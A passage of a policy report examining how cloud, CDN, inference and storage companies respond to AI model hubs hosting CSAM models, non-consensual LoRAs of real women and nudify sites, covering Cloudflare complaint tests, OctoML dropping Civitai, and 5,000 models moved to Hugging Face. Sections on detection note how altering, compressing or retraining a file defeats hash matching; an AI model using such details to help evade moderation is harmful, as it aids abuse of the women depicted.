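AWS's policy contains the test it applied to Parler, so its decision would depend largely on how well the hub finds and removes prohibited files. A hub that deletes the CSAM model within an hour and bans the uploader should be safe. If it leaves the file up for weeks, AWS could treat that as evidence that the whole hub is poorly moderated.

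Microsoft comes closest to promising proportionality. It says it will suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and will give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Google says only that a breach may lead to suspension or termination of the services involved. Vercel treats any violation as a serious breach of contract and can cut off the customer as soon as it gives notice. Backblaze could suspend the hub without warning over the CSAM model, and perhaps over the LoRA. Only one of the three files is clearly prohibited everywhere, and the hub could delete that file itself. Terminating the hub's service would also take down a million lawful files.

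Providers therefore have the most discretion in the cases where their customers most need to know the rules in advance. It is easy to predict what will happen to the CSAM model, but these documents don't show whether Cloudflare would tolerate the altered chat model, so a hub would find out only when somebody complained. A provider could fix this by adding a sentence that leaves decisions about lawful models to the hub, or a short list of the kinds of model it won't store.

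### Reporting sites to Cloudflare

The terms set out what a company may do, but a company can have strict terms and rarely enforce them. *Keeping the Lights On*, a 2026 report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, includes a small test of how Cloudflare handles complaints. None of the sites in the test was a model hub, but complaints about one would go through the same official reporting system.

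The report covers seven sites that use Cloudflare. Two are forums for videos of real deaths. ADL connects users of one of them, WatchPeopleDie, to at least six attacks. The others are a large forum for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), the neo-Nazi forum FashFront, the neo-Nazi publisher American Futurist, and two propaganda sites for the Islamic State (ISIS). ADL's researchers reported the sites through Cloudflare's official form. The form had no category for terrorism, violent extremism or graphic violence, so the closest choice was "Violent Threats and Harassment".

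Cloudflare gave no substantive answer to three of ADL's reports, and in a fourth case it referred ADL to the site's hosting company. It asked for more evidence about the two ISIS sites, although ADL says both homepages prominently displayed the group's symbols, footage and propaganda. Cloudflare provided American Futurist with domain registration, a CDN and visitor statistics. It took action against the site, then restored its services.

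Most of these replies are consistent with Cloudflare's published policy, including the referral to a host. A neutral company would also keep serving an unpleasant forum if its content was lawful. The ISIS cases are more damaging because judging them doesn't require an opinion about lawful speech. ISIS is a designated terrorist organisation, and Cloudflare's own rule is to keep sanctioned groups off its security services. Asking for proof is sensible when a site might belong to a journalist or researcher, but ADL found that at least two ISIS outlets were still using Cloudflare when its report came out.

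ADL gives no reason for either of Cloudflare's decisions about American Futurist, so they are hard to interpret. Cloudflare may have acted too quickly and corrected a mistake, or it may have had a good reason to act and then backed down. Either way, the person complaining and the public could not tell which rule it had applied. Customers had the same problem with the terminations of 2017 and 2019.

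ADL's report quotes no comment from Cloudflare except these replies. On its abuse page, Cloudflare responds to such criticism only in general terms, by restating its case for content neutrality.

ADL disputes the idea of a service that merely passes content through, correctly pointing out that a CDN stores copies of a site's pages on its own machines. But if Cloudflare deletes its copy, the original is still at the host. ADL's argument about hosts is stronger. Forwarding a complaint works only if the recipient might act on it, and many extremist sites use hosting companies that exist to ignore complaints. A person who objects to a LoRA could have the same problem with a hub that has already decided to keep it, because Cloudflare would forward the complaint to that same hub.

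Legal pressure has not forced a change so far. In 2019 Cloudflare told the US Treasury that it might have broken sanctions law by providing services to people linked to terrorist groups, and in April 2026 the Treasury closed its review without a penalty. Victims of a 2014 attack on a Jerusalem synagogue and their families sued the company in November 2024 for protecting the website of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which the United States designates as a terrorist organisation. The case is ongoing, according to the ADL.

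ADL contrasts Cloudflare with AWS, which forbids customers to encourage violence or terrorism, and with Vercel, which has a similar rule and also bars graphic content and hate speech. The documents support this contrast, since Cloudflare's rule against inciting violence covers only content it stores, whereas AWS's policy covers all its services, including its CDN. But ADL compared AWS's written policy with Cloudflare's behaviour. AWS hosted Parler for two and a half years before it acted, and because ADL did not report any sites to AWS, it can't show that AWS would have responded sooner or removed more.

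Seven reports are also too few to measure how often Cloudflare acts, and ADL chose sites that it expected to be a problem. Cloudflare could provide better evidence. Its transparency reports count complaints about content it hosts. Cloudflare says most of the reports it receives are about its pass-through services, but for those it counts only complaints from governments and complaints about technical abuse such as phishing. People outside the company therefore can't work out what share of the other complaints about those services led to any action.

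ADL wants Cloudflare to withdraw service from sites "dedicated solely to inciting or celebrating violence and harm". For sites that mix harmless and harmful content, it accepts that a more precise approach may be appropriate. Almost every large model hub has such a mix, so ADL, one of Cloudflare's harshest critics, has not made a case for cutting off a hub because of a few of its files. Its argument would apply much better to a site that offered only models for making sexual images of real people.

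## OctoML ends its business with Civitai (2023)

In December 2023 OctoML, a Seattle startup that ran AI models for other businesses, ended its relationship with Civitai, a large model hub. It did so four days after the technology news site 404 Media reported on OctoML's internal messages. OctoML was one of Civitai's suppliers, but it was neither a storage company nor a CDN.

Civitai had opened an image generator on its site that September. Users picked a model and typed a prompt, a short description of the picture. OctoML was the inference provider, meaning it received the prompt, ran the model on servers rented from AWS and returned the image. The journalist Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* gives Civitai's own figure of 3 million images a day. The company had 15 employees at the time.

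### From the first report to the termination

PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) describes Civitai's "bounties", which offered rewards for realistic images of real people. In November, 404 Media had already found sexual images on the site depicting celebrities, influencers and private citizens, most of them women.

404 Media's *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, published on December 5, drew on OctoML's internal Slack messages, in which staff discussed images they were generating for Civitai that "could be categorized as child pornography". One message described a short, fairly innocent prompt that had produced such an image. According to Best of AI, a site that summarises technology news, co-founder Thierry Moreau had raised ethical concerns, but OctoML kept the contract.

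The same day, Civitai set its generator to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also introduced a compulsory embedding, a small file that steers what a model draws, to keep children out of any image whose prompt had a mature theme. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* tested the celebrity filter two days later and found that it blocked prompts about two famous singers but let through sexual images of other celebrities.

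OctoML at first indicated it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. OctoML added its own filter, which blocked all sexually explicit images, including lawful images of imaginary adults. A Civitai community manager warned users that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block safe pictures too. Users whose requests failed saw the message "Blocked by OctoML" and a link to OctoML's contact form. Civitai told them it was looking for another provider "who believes in the open source way".

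On Saturday, December 9, OctoML told 404 Media that it had decided to end the relationship, citing its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI". That morning Civitai had posted that it had found "a new potential inference partner", which it did not name, and that explicit images might return the next day.

### Why OctoML left after it had installed a filter

In its statement, OctoML mentioned no broken rule and no notice period. Its staff had known about the images before the report, so they learned little from it about their customer. But after December 5 OctoML could no longer claim not to know what it was producing. No American court had settled how the law applied to AI-generated CSAM, so OctoML had good reason to worry about its liability as well as its reputation.

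The filter makes this explanation less convincing. Once OctoML had a filter meant to block all explicit images, leaving Civitai could prevent only the few that got past it. Perhaps OctoML did not trust the filter, or perhaps the relationship was no longer worth the trouble, since Civitai was sending annoyed users to OctoML's contact form and looking for a replacement. OctoML did not respond to 404 Media's questions, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which reason mattered most.

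By leaving, OctoML also gave up its ability to filter Civitai's requests. Civitai wanted a supplier that would handle the requests OctoML refused, so the next provider was likely to be more permissive. OctoML could have offered to keep generating only the safe images, but it could not have stopped Civitai from sending the explicit requests elsewhere. Any lasting improvement is more likely to come from Civitai's own filters, which did not depend on OctoML. Civitai introduced them in response to the press coverage, before OctoML took any action.

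### What Civitai lost and what it kept

Civitai lost OctoML, the company that ran its generator, but the generator still partly worked at first. 404 Media initially reported that it had stopped working, then corrected the report because the model it had tested was down but others still ran.

Neither 404 Media nor Engadget reported any interruption to downloads, and there is no technical reason to expect one. A Civitai download link from the previous month led to Cloudflare's R2 storage, and OctoML had no part in delivering the file. So on the Saturday OctoML left, a user with a suitable graphics card could still download a model and make the same images at home, without either company's filter. Only users who lacked the hardware or patience to do this lost anything.

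The indirect threat to the files was larger. Generation brought in most of Civitai's income in 2024, so without a company to run its models, Civitai would soon have struggled to pay for storing them. It evidently found one, since it earned that income. Replacing OctoML was probably fairly easy, because a new inference provider needs copies of only the popular models.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory was worried about the downloads. Later in December he published a study of child abuse images in the data used to train image generators. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, and gave Civitai as an example of a platform without adequate safeguards. Civitai's compulsory embedding worked only in the site's own generator, so it did not address this criticism. Thiel directed his request at the hubs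 and did not ask Cloudflare or Amazon to act against them.

### Making an image and storing a model

OctoML had a much weaker claim to neutrality than a storage company, because it generated the images itself. Cloudflare could argue that The Daily Stormer's articles would exist whether or not it carried them, but an image OctoML refused to generate would not exist unless somebody else made it.

OctoML also had information that a storage company lacks, because it received each prompt and produced each picture. It probably knew more about Civitai's generator than visitors to the site did. Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, said that less than 20% of the content people posted there was "PG-13 or above". Yet by the evening of December 5 Civitai had applied the new embedding to 1.4 million images, nearly half of a normal day's output, and it did so only when a prompt contained a mature theme or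 keyword. Both figures can be right, since people post only some of what they generate and a keyword can flag a prompt that isn't mature. But a provider that judged Civitai by its public pages would have underestimated how much of the demand was for mature images.

Finally, OctoML could refuse to generate one image and still generate the next. It therefore lacked the usual excuse for not acting against a customer, which is that the provider can only cut the customer off entirely. Being able to refuse individual images also meant that OctoML had less need to terminate any customer.

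OctoML ran the computation, but the user wrote the prompt and Civitai supplied the model, so both were closer to the decision about what to draw. This is a reasonable argument for letting Civitai set most of the rules, but it doesn't make OctoML neutral. A shop that prints photographs also works to order, and few people would expect it to print whatever a customer brings in.

Maier's defence of open hosting supports the distinction between hosting models and generating images. When Goldman asked him why Civitai did not simply ban explicit content, he cited the biblical parable of the weeds, in which a farmer lets weeds grow among his wheat because pulling them up would uproot the wheat too. He said that hobbyists who train models on nudity also improve how those models draw ordinary people, and that leaving out some body parts had made fingers look wrong. If he is right, removing such models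 from a hub would set back harmless uses. But refusing to generate a particular picture leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the parable gives no reason to generate everything users ask for.

Civitai has since made a similar distinction in its own rules. When Civitai (2025) restricted its free credits to safe-for-work images in October 2025, it still let users spend them on training LoRAs, which it called "SFW infrastructure work". That takes the distinction too far. The company that makes an image has the stronger duty to refuse it, but that doesn't make the LoRA file harmless. A LoRA can produce thousands of images on thousands of machines, so one file can easily do more harm than one request.

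### Amazon's part

Amazon's servers did the computing, and Amazon earned money from it. 404 Media and Engadget both mention the servers, but neither reports any statement or action by Amazon.

AWS's policy gave it grounds to intervene, but its customer was OctoML, and Civitai was OctoML's customer. Under the test AWS had described after removing Parler, it would have asked whether OctoML was able and willing to stop the prohibited images. A filter on all explicit content within days would probably have been enough.

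Amazon rented out the machines, so its role was somewhere between OctoML's and a storage company's. It supplied the computing power to make the images, but it did not choose the model or receive the prompts as part of its own service. It could more plausibly than OctoML say that it did not know what was happening, at least until December 5. In 2019 Voxility cut off the servers behind 8chan's replacement host without waiting for the companies in between to act. Amazon never had to decide whether to do the same, because OctoML ended its business with Civitai first.

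### Civitai's suppliers since 2023

Running models is still the part of Civitai's business that depends most on other companies. Some of the limits are purely technical. Civitai once expanded its generator well beyond the roughly 200 models it had supported, then had to reverse the change because its infrastructure could not handle it.

Other restrictions come from the companies that develop the models. Stability AI, which created Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from July 31, 2025. Civitai removed Stability's core models from its generator to comply, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Stability could impose the ban through its licence, although it did not run the generator or rent Civitai any machines.

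Civitai also sells access to models that their developers run. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the hub's weekly updates, records that in October 2026 Civitai retired the video model Sora 2 after OpenAI shut down the service behind it. Civitai also retired Google's Imagen 4, which had not completed an image since August. The same update fixed a fault that displayed an outside provider's content refusal as a general system error. Refusals from suppliers had become routine for Civitai by 2026, although "Blocked by OctoML" had been a crisis in 2023.

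The generator now marks some models "SFW only" because their licences prohibit mature content. For one model, MiniMax H3, Civitai displays the terms for on-site use next to those for using downloaded weights. Developers can therefore set different rules for running a model and keeping a copy, much as AWS and Microsoft do in their own policies.

### Two sites with one set of files

In August 2025 Civitai introduced Civitai Green, a view of its website without explicit content, and in October it turned this into a separate site that accepted credit cards. Civitai blamed payment companies, which had told it to remove explicit content or lose their services, and promised that its main site would stay "freedom-first".

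The promise lasted about six months. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 the main .com site became safe-for-work and mature content moved to a new .red address. It attributes the move largely to payment companies. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's advertisement, gives the same month and says the .red site accepts only cryptocurrency.

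The two sites still share their models. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, but it "stays one model", with the same files and download counts, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement. Civitai checks the .com listing for mature content.

Since the split, a CDN or DNS company that objected to the mature site could drop the .red address without cutting off all of Civitai. A storage company couldn't do the same, because deleting a model's only stored copy would remove the file from both sites. The separate listings also make it harder for a provider to judge a model's purpose by its page, because the same file might have an innocent description on one site and an explicit one on the other.

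Civitai presented the separate sites as a first step towards "deCivitai", a plan for thousands of communities to run their own versions of the hub under their own rules. Its stated aim is to prevent any payment company, government or "other gatekeeper" from shutting them all down. Each community would still need someone to store and deliver its files. If a provider cut off one community, the others would not be affected, but a small community would have less money and bargaining power than Civitai when looking for a new host.

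### Whether storage or delivery companies have cut off a hub

OctoML is one of two suppliers known to have publicly ended service to Civitai. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the other, a card processor, stopped handling Civitai's payments in May 2025. Civitai banned models of real people around the same time. Neither supplier stored or delivered weight files. When Tensor.Art, a similar hub, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, it too named payment companies as the reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

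These cases involve two of the best-known image-model hubs, which reporters watch closely. A storage company or CDN could drop a small hub without either of them announcing it, so the lack of a prominent case is weak evidence that it has never happened. It is stronger evidence that none has dropped Civitai, because through three years of hostile coverage the only suppliers that publicly left were the one that generated its images and the one that processed its payments.

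## Models of real people move from Civitai to Hugging Face (2025)

On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. By mid-July its users had put more than 5,000 of those models on Hugging Face. No storage company or CDN is known to have dropped either hub over them. But the move is a useful test of Cloudflare's principle that the organisation closest to the content should judge it, and it provides figures for estimating what a provider would take offline by cutting off a whole hub.

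### Why Civitai banned the models

Civitai's earlier rules applied more to the pictures on its site than to the models that could make them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, quote a rule against portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context". An uploader could comply by choosing modest sample pictures, regardless of what the LoRA would generate on a user's own machine.

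Payment companies wanted further restrictions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai then banned it entirely. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gave the end of that week as the deadline. The update also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law on non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act.

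The ban applied to celebrities and private individuals, whether clothed or nude. It also covered fan art of a film character if the picture used the actor's face. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return.

Uploaders could still access their own files for "a short period of time". Some users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at new rules, and the announcement made them hurry.

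### How many models there were

A few months before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute had used Civitai's public data interface to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, four in five of which were LoRAs. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 433 times each.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found nearly the same number with a different method. They counted 33,804 add-on files, or 15% of all those on the site, that had a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data, which marks models of real people. They used language models to work out whom the files depicted and identified 8,243 different people. Civitai could also use the flag to find most of these models whenever it decided to.

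To compare the two hubs, Hawkins and colleagues searched each for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs. They left out rarely downloaded models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those models | about 78,000 a month | about 1.48 million in total |

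The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The Civitai sample contained only LoRAs, the usual format for models of real people, while the Hugging Face sample contained other kinds of model too. Hugging Face also publishes only monthly downloads, while the Civitai figure is a lifetime total. At a constant rate, the 197 Hugging Face models would have matched that total in 19 months, so Hugging Face was already a significant source before the migration.

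About 96% of the models of real people in this sample depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians, and 14 depicted performers in pornography. More than 1,000 of the tagged models also had an Instagram tag, and one of their subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers.

It is harder to tell how many of the models were meant for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid the models' purpose to stay within Civitai's rules. This is plausible, but the researchers did not generate images with the models and could not see what users did after downloading them.

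Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. Five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000 by the time of the ban, which is reasonably close to the "at least 50,000" deletions reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### How 404 Media identified the copies

Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, old Civitai address and hash. The archivists kept their own index of what they had saved, with the same details and the location of each copy. 404 Media compared the two and found more than 5,000 models back online on Hugging Face.

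That number is a minimum, because the method could not find copies that were on other sites or missing from the index. 404 Media also does not say how many matches relied on the hash. A matching name is weaker evidence than a matching hash, which practically proves that two files are identical.

Many of the copies had titles such as "Test model", and nothing on their Hugging Face pages revealed whom they depicted. Others were much easier to recognise. A week later, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a follow-up by the news site Transformer, described dozens of models with explicit file names, in folders alongside models for sexual poses. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded most of the material.

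### Hugging Face's rules and response

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". A LoRA that can draw an actress clothed or nude is not obviously sexual content. 404 Media concluded that the policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, while Transformer considered those with pornographic labels a clear violation. Both readings are reasonable, since they concern different files.

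Hugging Face's rules may once have been stricter. Hawkins and colleagues quote an earlier ban on content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would have covered all the copies. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that the current policy dates from April 10, 2025. If Hugging Face dropped the broader rule in that revision, it did so six weeks before Civitai's ban, when the rule would have become most useful. The policy still requires uploaders to reduce the risk that a file "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face therefore already has a rule about what a file can produce, but that rule does not mention sexual images of adults.

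Hugging Face had already been inconsistent about models of real people. 404 Media had reported that the company removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer that staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked for reports of it. Transformer sent links to every model in its article, and by July 24 Hugging Face had removed some of the models. A video model whose description referred to a film an actress made at 15 was still available, and the most prolific uploaders still had their accounts.

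Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that most of those accounts still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. Another user was offering more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress. A month later Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people remained.

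Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 copies are left. Shultz's "dozens" suggests that Hugging Face removed many of the obvious ones. It is little evidence about files with titles like "Test model", because he was describing models that named their subjects.

### Whether the closest organisation should judge

Hugging Face stores its files with Amazon, not Cloudflare, but under Cloudflare's principle any supplier should send complaints to the hub. Transformer did almost exactly that, giving Hugging Face a precise list of addresses. Hugging Face removed some of the listed items and gave no public reason for keeping the rest. A provider forwarding an ordinary person's complaint would probably have achieved no more.

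The principle does better on precision, because Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models and kept the others online, which no storage company could have done without Civitai's help. Hubs can also enforce a rule well when they want to. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making realistic pictures of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate CSAM.

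However, Civitai banned models of real people because payment companies required it. Unlike Amazon or Cloudflare, these companies neither stored nor delivered the files. They had a lot of leverage but no particular knowledge of any one model, so the resulting rule was broad. The deleted files that reappeared on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media thought people might reasonably want to use to mock him.

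The copying also left Hugging Face responsible for files it knew little about. On Civitai, each model came with a title, tags, a description and sample pictures. Hugging Face received many of the same files with almost none of this information, so it knew less about them than Civitai or two researchers in Zurich did. It could have asked for the list of deleted hashes and searched for them, but there is no sign that it did.

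Hugging Face has less of an excuse when it runs models itself. Its "Spaces" let visitors use a model in the browser while it runs on Hugging Face's machines, so the company is in much the same position as OctoML. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the code of the most popular Spaces for generating media. Only 3% checked the images they produced, and none checked what users submitted.

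They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. The sample came from a handful of new Spaces, and a language model did most of the classifying, so the percentages may not hold for the whole site.

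Two days after the report, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face asking for an explanation (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards and said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. In August AI Forensics announced a working prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype shows that Hugging Face had another option, though it doesn't disprove the company's claim, because testing a tool is easier than filtering everything people do with it.

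Cloudflare's principle therefore identifies the right organisation to ask first, but it doesn't cover a hub that responds slowly or only in part. If a provider always waits for the hub, someone with a complaint about the hub's inaction can only take the complaint to court.

### Five thousand files out of three million

In September 2026 Nvidia, the chip company, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the hub's size at more than 3 million models. The copies' share of the hub depends on the date:

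- Early 2025, 1.2 million models: 5,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 0.42%, or 1 in 240
- September 2026, 3 million models: 5,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.17%, or 1 in 600

The hub's size in July 2025 was between these two figures. By the later figure, a storage company that ended service to Hugging Face would take down 599 other models for each copy it removed. It would also take down most of the hub's 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site.

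A count of files gives a popular model the same weight as an unused one, so downloads are a useful check. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined, models of real people accounted for about 1.2% of monthly downloads on Hugging Face. That share is small but larger than the 1 in 240 found by counting files, and it covers only two families of image models.

The harm is not small just because these models are a small share of the hub's files, since one LoRA can produce any number of images of the same woman. The share does matter when choosing a remedy. Hugging Face can delete 5,000 files and leave everything else alone, so a provider would find it very hard to defend ending its whole service unless Hugging Face had refused to act. Even at Civitai, where about 15% of the add-on files depicted a real person before the ban, a provider that ended service would have taken down five or six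 other add-on files for each one that did.

Termination would also harm Hugging Face's other users more than the archivists. If the copies were about as large as the 151-megabyte LoRA behind the 2023 Civitai link, all 5,000 would take up about 755 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. The archivists could upload them elsewhere within days, but other users would have to wait for Hugging Face to move 20 petabytes or more, or find their own copies.

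Amazon and Google store and deliver Hugging Face's files, and Transformer lists both among Hugging Face's investors. This gave them another reason not to cut it off, because doing so would have damaged their own investment. None of the reports about the copies mentions any action by either company.

### What a storage company could recognise

A model is easiest to judge in context. GitHub, a site for sharing code, bans projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and judges each project in context, including how its owner configures and markets it. A storage company has little of this context. It may see a file name, but it couldn't tell from "Test model" what the model is for.

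Someone who opens a weight file can sometimes learn a good deal about the training pictures without running the model, because the software that trains a LoRA often writes notes into the file, including captions for those pictures. Wagner and Cetinic extracted these notes from many of Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models, and in about 11,000 cases could tell which captioning system the creator had used. Around half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term in them. But many files have no captions, and a caption about a dress or a pose need not name the person. Sexual captions would also look much the same whether the model depicted a real person or an imaginary character.

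A file's hash does not show what the file is for, but it stays the same when the file is renamed. Anyone with Wagner and Cetinic's list of hashes could therefore identify exact copies despite the archivists' generic titles. Removing the captions or putting the LoRA in an archive with other files would produce a file whose hash is not on the list.

Hugging Face's storage system could probably still catch a lightly altered copy. The system splits a 151-megabyte LoRA into roughly 2,300 chunks. Removing the captions would change a few chunks at the beginning and leave the rest the same, so a search for files that share most of their chunks with a banned one should find the copy. The search would not help with a LoRA that someone had compressed or retrained, since few if any chunks would match.

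A tester can learn somewhat more by running the model. They could ask a LoRA for a portrait and recognise a famous singer, but hardly any tester would recognise the woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. No test can show whether the person depicted consented. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require uploaders to provide evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person, which would be much more practical than asking a storage company to guess.

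### Deleting one file from shared storage

Because Hugging Face's repositories hold only pointers to shared blocks, deleting a model takes several steps.

1. The hub removes the pointer or blocks access to the repository, so that users can no longer request the file. Repositories keep a history of their files, as Hugging Face explains in its documentation, so removing a file from the latest version leaves the earlier one in place. The hub has to close the repository or clear its history as well.
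2. It finds the other copies. If three users upload the same LoRA, the system stores the contents once and creates three pointers. Removing one pointer leaves two working downloads.
3. It discards the chunks that no remaining file needs. Any chunk that a lawful file also uses has to stay.

Shared storage makes removal easier for the hub, which can trace every copy from a single report. Amazon doesn't have the hub's records, so it could only delete whole blocks, at the risk of damaging other people's files.

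### Files that users already hold

None of these steps affects a file on somebody's own computer. By the start of 2025, users had downloaded Civitai's "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times. For a model with the average 433 downloads, even if just one download in 400 went to someone willing to share it again, the chance that at least one of them could do so would be about 66%:

1 − (399/400)^433 ≈ 0.66

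Many models had far fewer downloads than the average, so this overstates the chance for a typical one. But the archivists were organised, had software for uploading models in batches and received several days' warning, so they did not depend on luck. Civitai could have given them less time by closing public downloads before it announced the ban, although creators who lost their only copies would have had reason to complain.

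Still, the ban had a considerable effect. 404 Media found copies of about a tenth of the 50,000 or more deleted models. Some of the rest were surely on private machines or other sites, but they were no longer on a popular hub with pictures, search and a button for generating images. Tensor.Art restricted similar models that July, which left fewer easy places to move to. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* had predicted that the ban would make such images significantly harder to produce, at least for a time. Experienced users who knew about the archive probably lost little, as the evidence from forums also suggests, but people who simply typed a name into a search box lost much more.

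Closing accounts would have made the copying harder. One user had uploaded 975 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, and a few accounts seem to have uploaded most of the copies on Hugging Face. Banned users can open new accounts, but they would have had to upload everything again, and Hugging Face could have checked the new files against hashes of the ones it had removed.

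Anyone can also make a new model. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues cite, training a LoRA takes as few as 20 pictures of a person, a powerful home graphics card and perhaps 15 minutes. A hub that blocked every known hash would still have to judge each newly uploaded LoRA of the same woman.

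## Nudify sites served by Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon (2025–2026)

Users of a nudify site don't need the good graphics card or the degree of skill it takes to train a LoRA of one woman. They upload a woman's photograph, and the site runs an image model on its own or rented machines and returns a fake nude within minutes. These sites exist almost entirely for this abusive purpose, so a provider that drops one has far less reason to worry about lawful users than a provider that drops a model hub.

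For *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025), Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that deals with online abuse, picked ten sites from the top of online rankings and tested them with AI-generated pictures of adults and children. Most gave users a few free images and then sold credits or subscriptions. Some told users not to upload photographs of people who had not agreed, but none checked for consent. A few sites refused the pictures of children, but most accepted them.

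### Two surveys of the companies behind the sites

Santiago Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis published the first survey in July 2025 on the subscription news site Indicator. They reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand and inspected the source code of their pages. Judging by that code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to host or deliver 62 of the sites. Users could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account.

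The second survey, *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), covers 181 sites. It comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online extremism and abuse. ISD's researchers found the sites through search engines and links in social media posts, then checked by hand that each could make sexualised images. In March 2026 they ran an automated scan of the sites' technical records and found that Cloudflare served 104 of them and Vercel served 28.

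| | Lakatos and Mantzarlis | ISD |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 85 | 181 |
| Kind of site | Sellers of fake nudes made from photographs | The same, plus face-swap, video and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards |
| Evidence | Source code | Domain registrations, DNS, security certificates, response headers |
| Result | Amazon or Cloudflare: 62 | Cloudflare: 104; Vercel: 28 |

DNS records and headers are good evidence of which company delivers a site to visitors. A DNS lookup shows which network the site's name points to, and headers, short lines sent before the page, often identify the company that handled the request. But Cloudflare hides the address of the underlying host, so a site that ISD counted under Cloudflare could keep its files with Amazon or an obscure company abroad.

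The headers also don't show which of Cloudflare's rules apply. Cloudflare lists Pages and Workers, two of its tools for building websites, among the products that can make it the host. Its stricter rules for stored content would cover a nudify site built with these tools, but not one that used only the CDN.

Source code can also be misleading because a page may load one script from an Amazon address and everything else from another company. This is presumably why Lakatos and Mantzarlis wrote "suggests".

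Neither method identifies the company in OctoML's position, which receives the photographs and generates the nudes on its graphics processors. Vercel typically serves the pages and buttons, and the model can run elsewhere. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) mapped the companies and tools involved in fake intimate images and knew of no study that linked nudify sites to the models they run.

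The two surveys counted different things, so their results don't establish a trend. Cloudflare's share of ISD's sample was about 57%. In the earlier sample, 62 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare. Cloudflare's share fell between the surveys if at least 49 of those sites used it, and rose if fewer did. Vercel also runs much of its service on Amazon's cloud, so one survey could have counted a site as Amazon's and the other as Vercel's.

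The two studies also sampled different sites. A follow-up article by Indicator (2025) estimated that ten leading nudify sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025. ISD's ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million a month from December to February. Both figures rest on outside estimates of traffic, but a fivefold rise in a few months seems unlikely. ISD used a wider definition, which probably included some popular face-swap and editing tools. An unknown number of the 104 sites it counted for Cloudflare and the 28 for Vercel are also general tools that people misuse.

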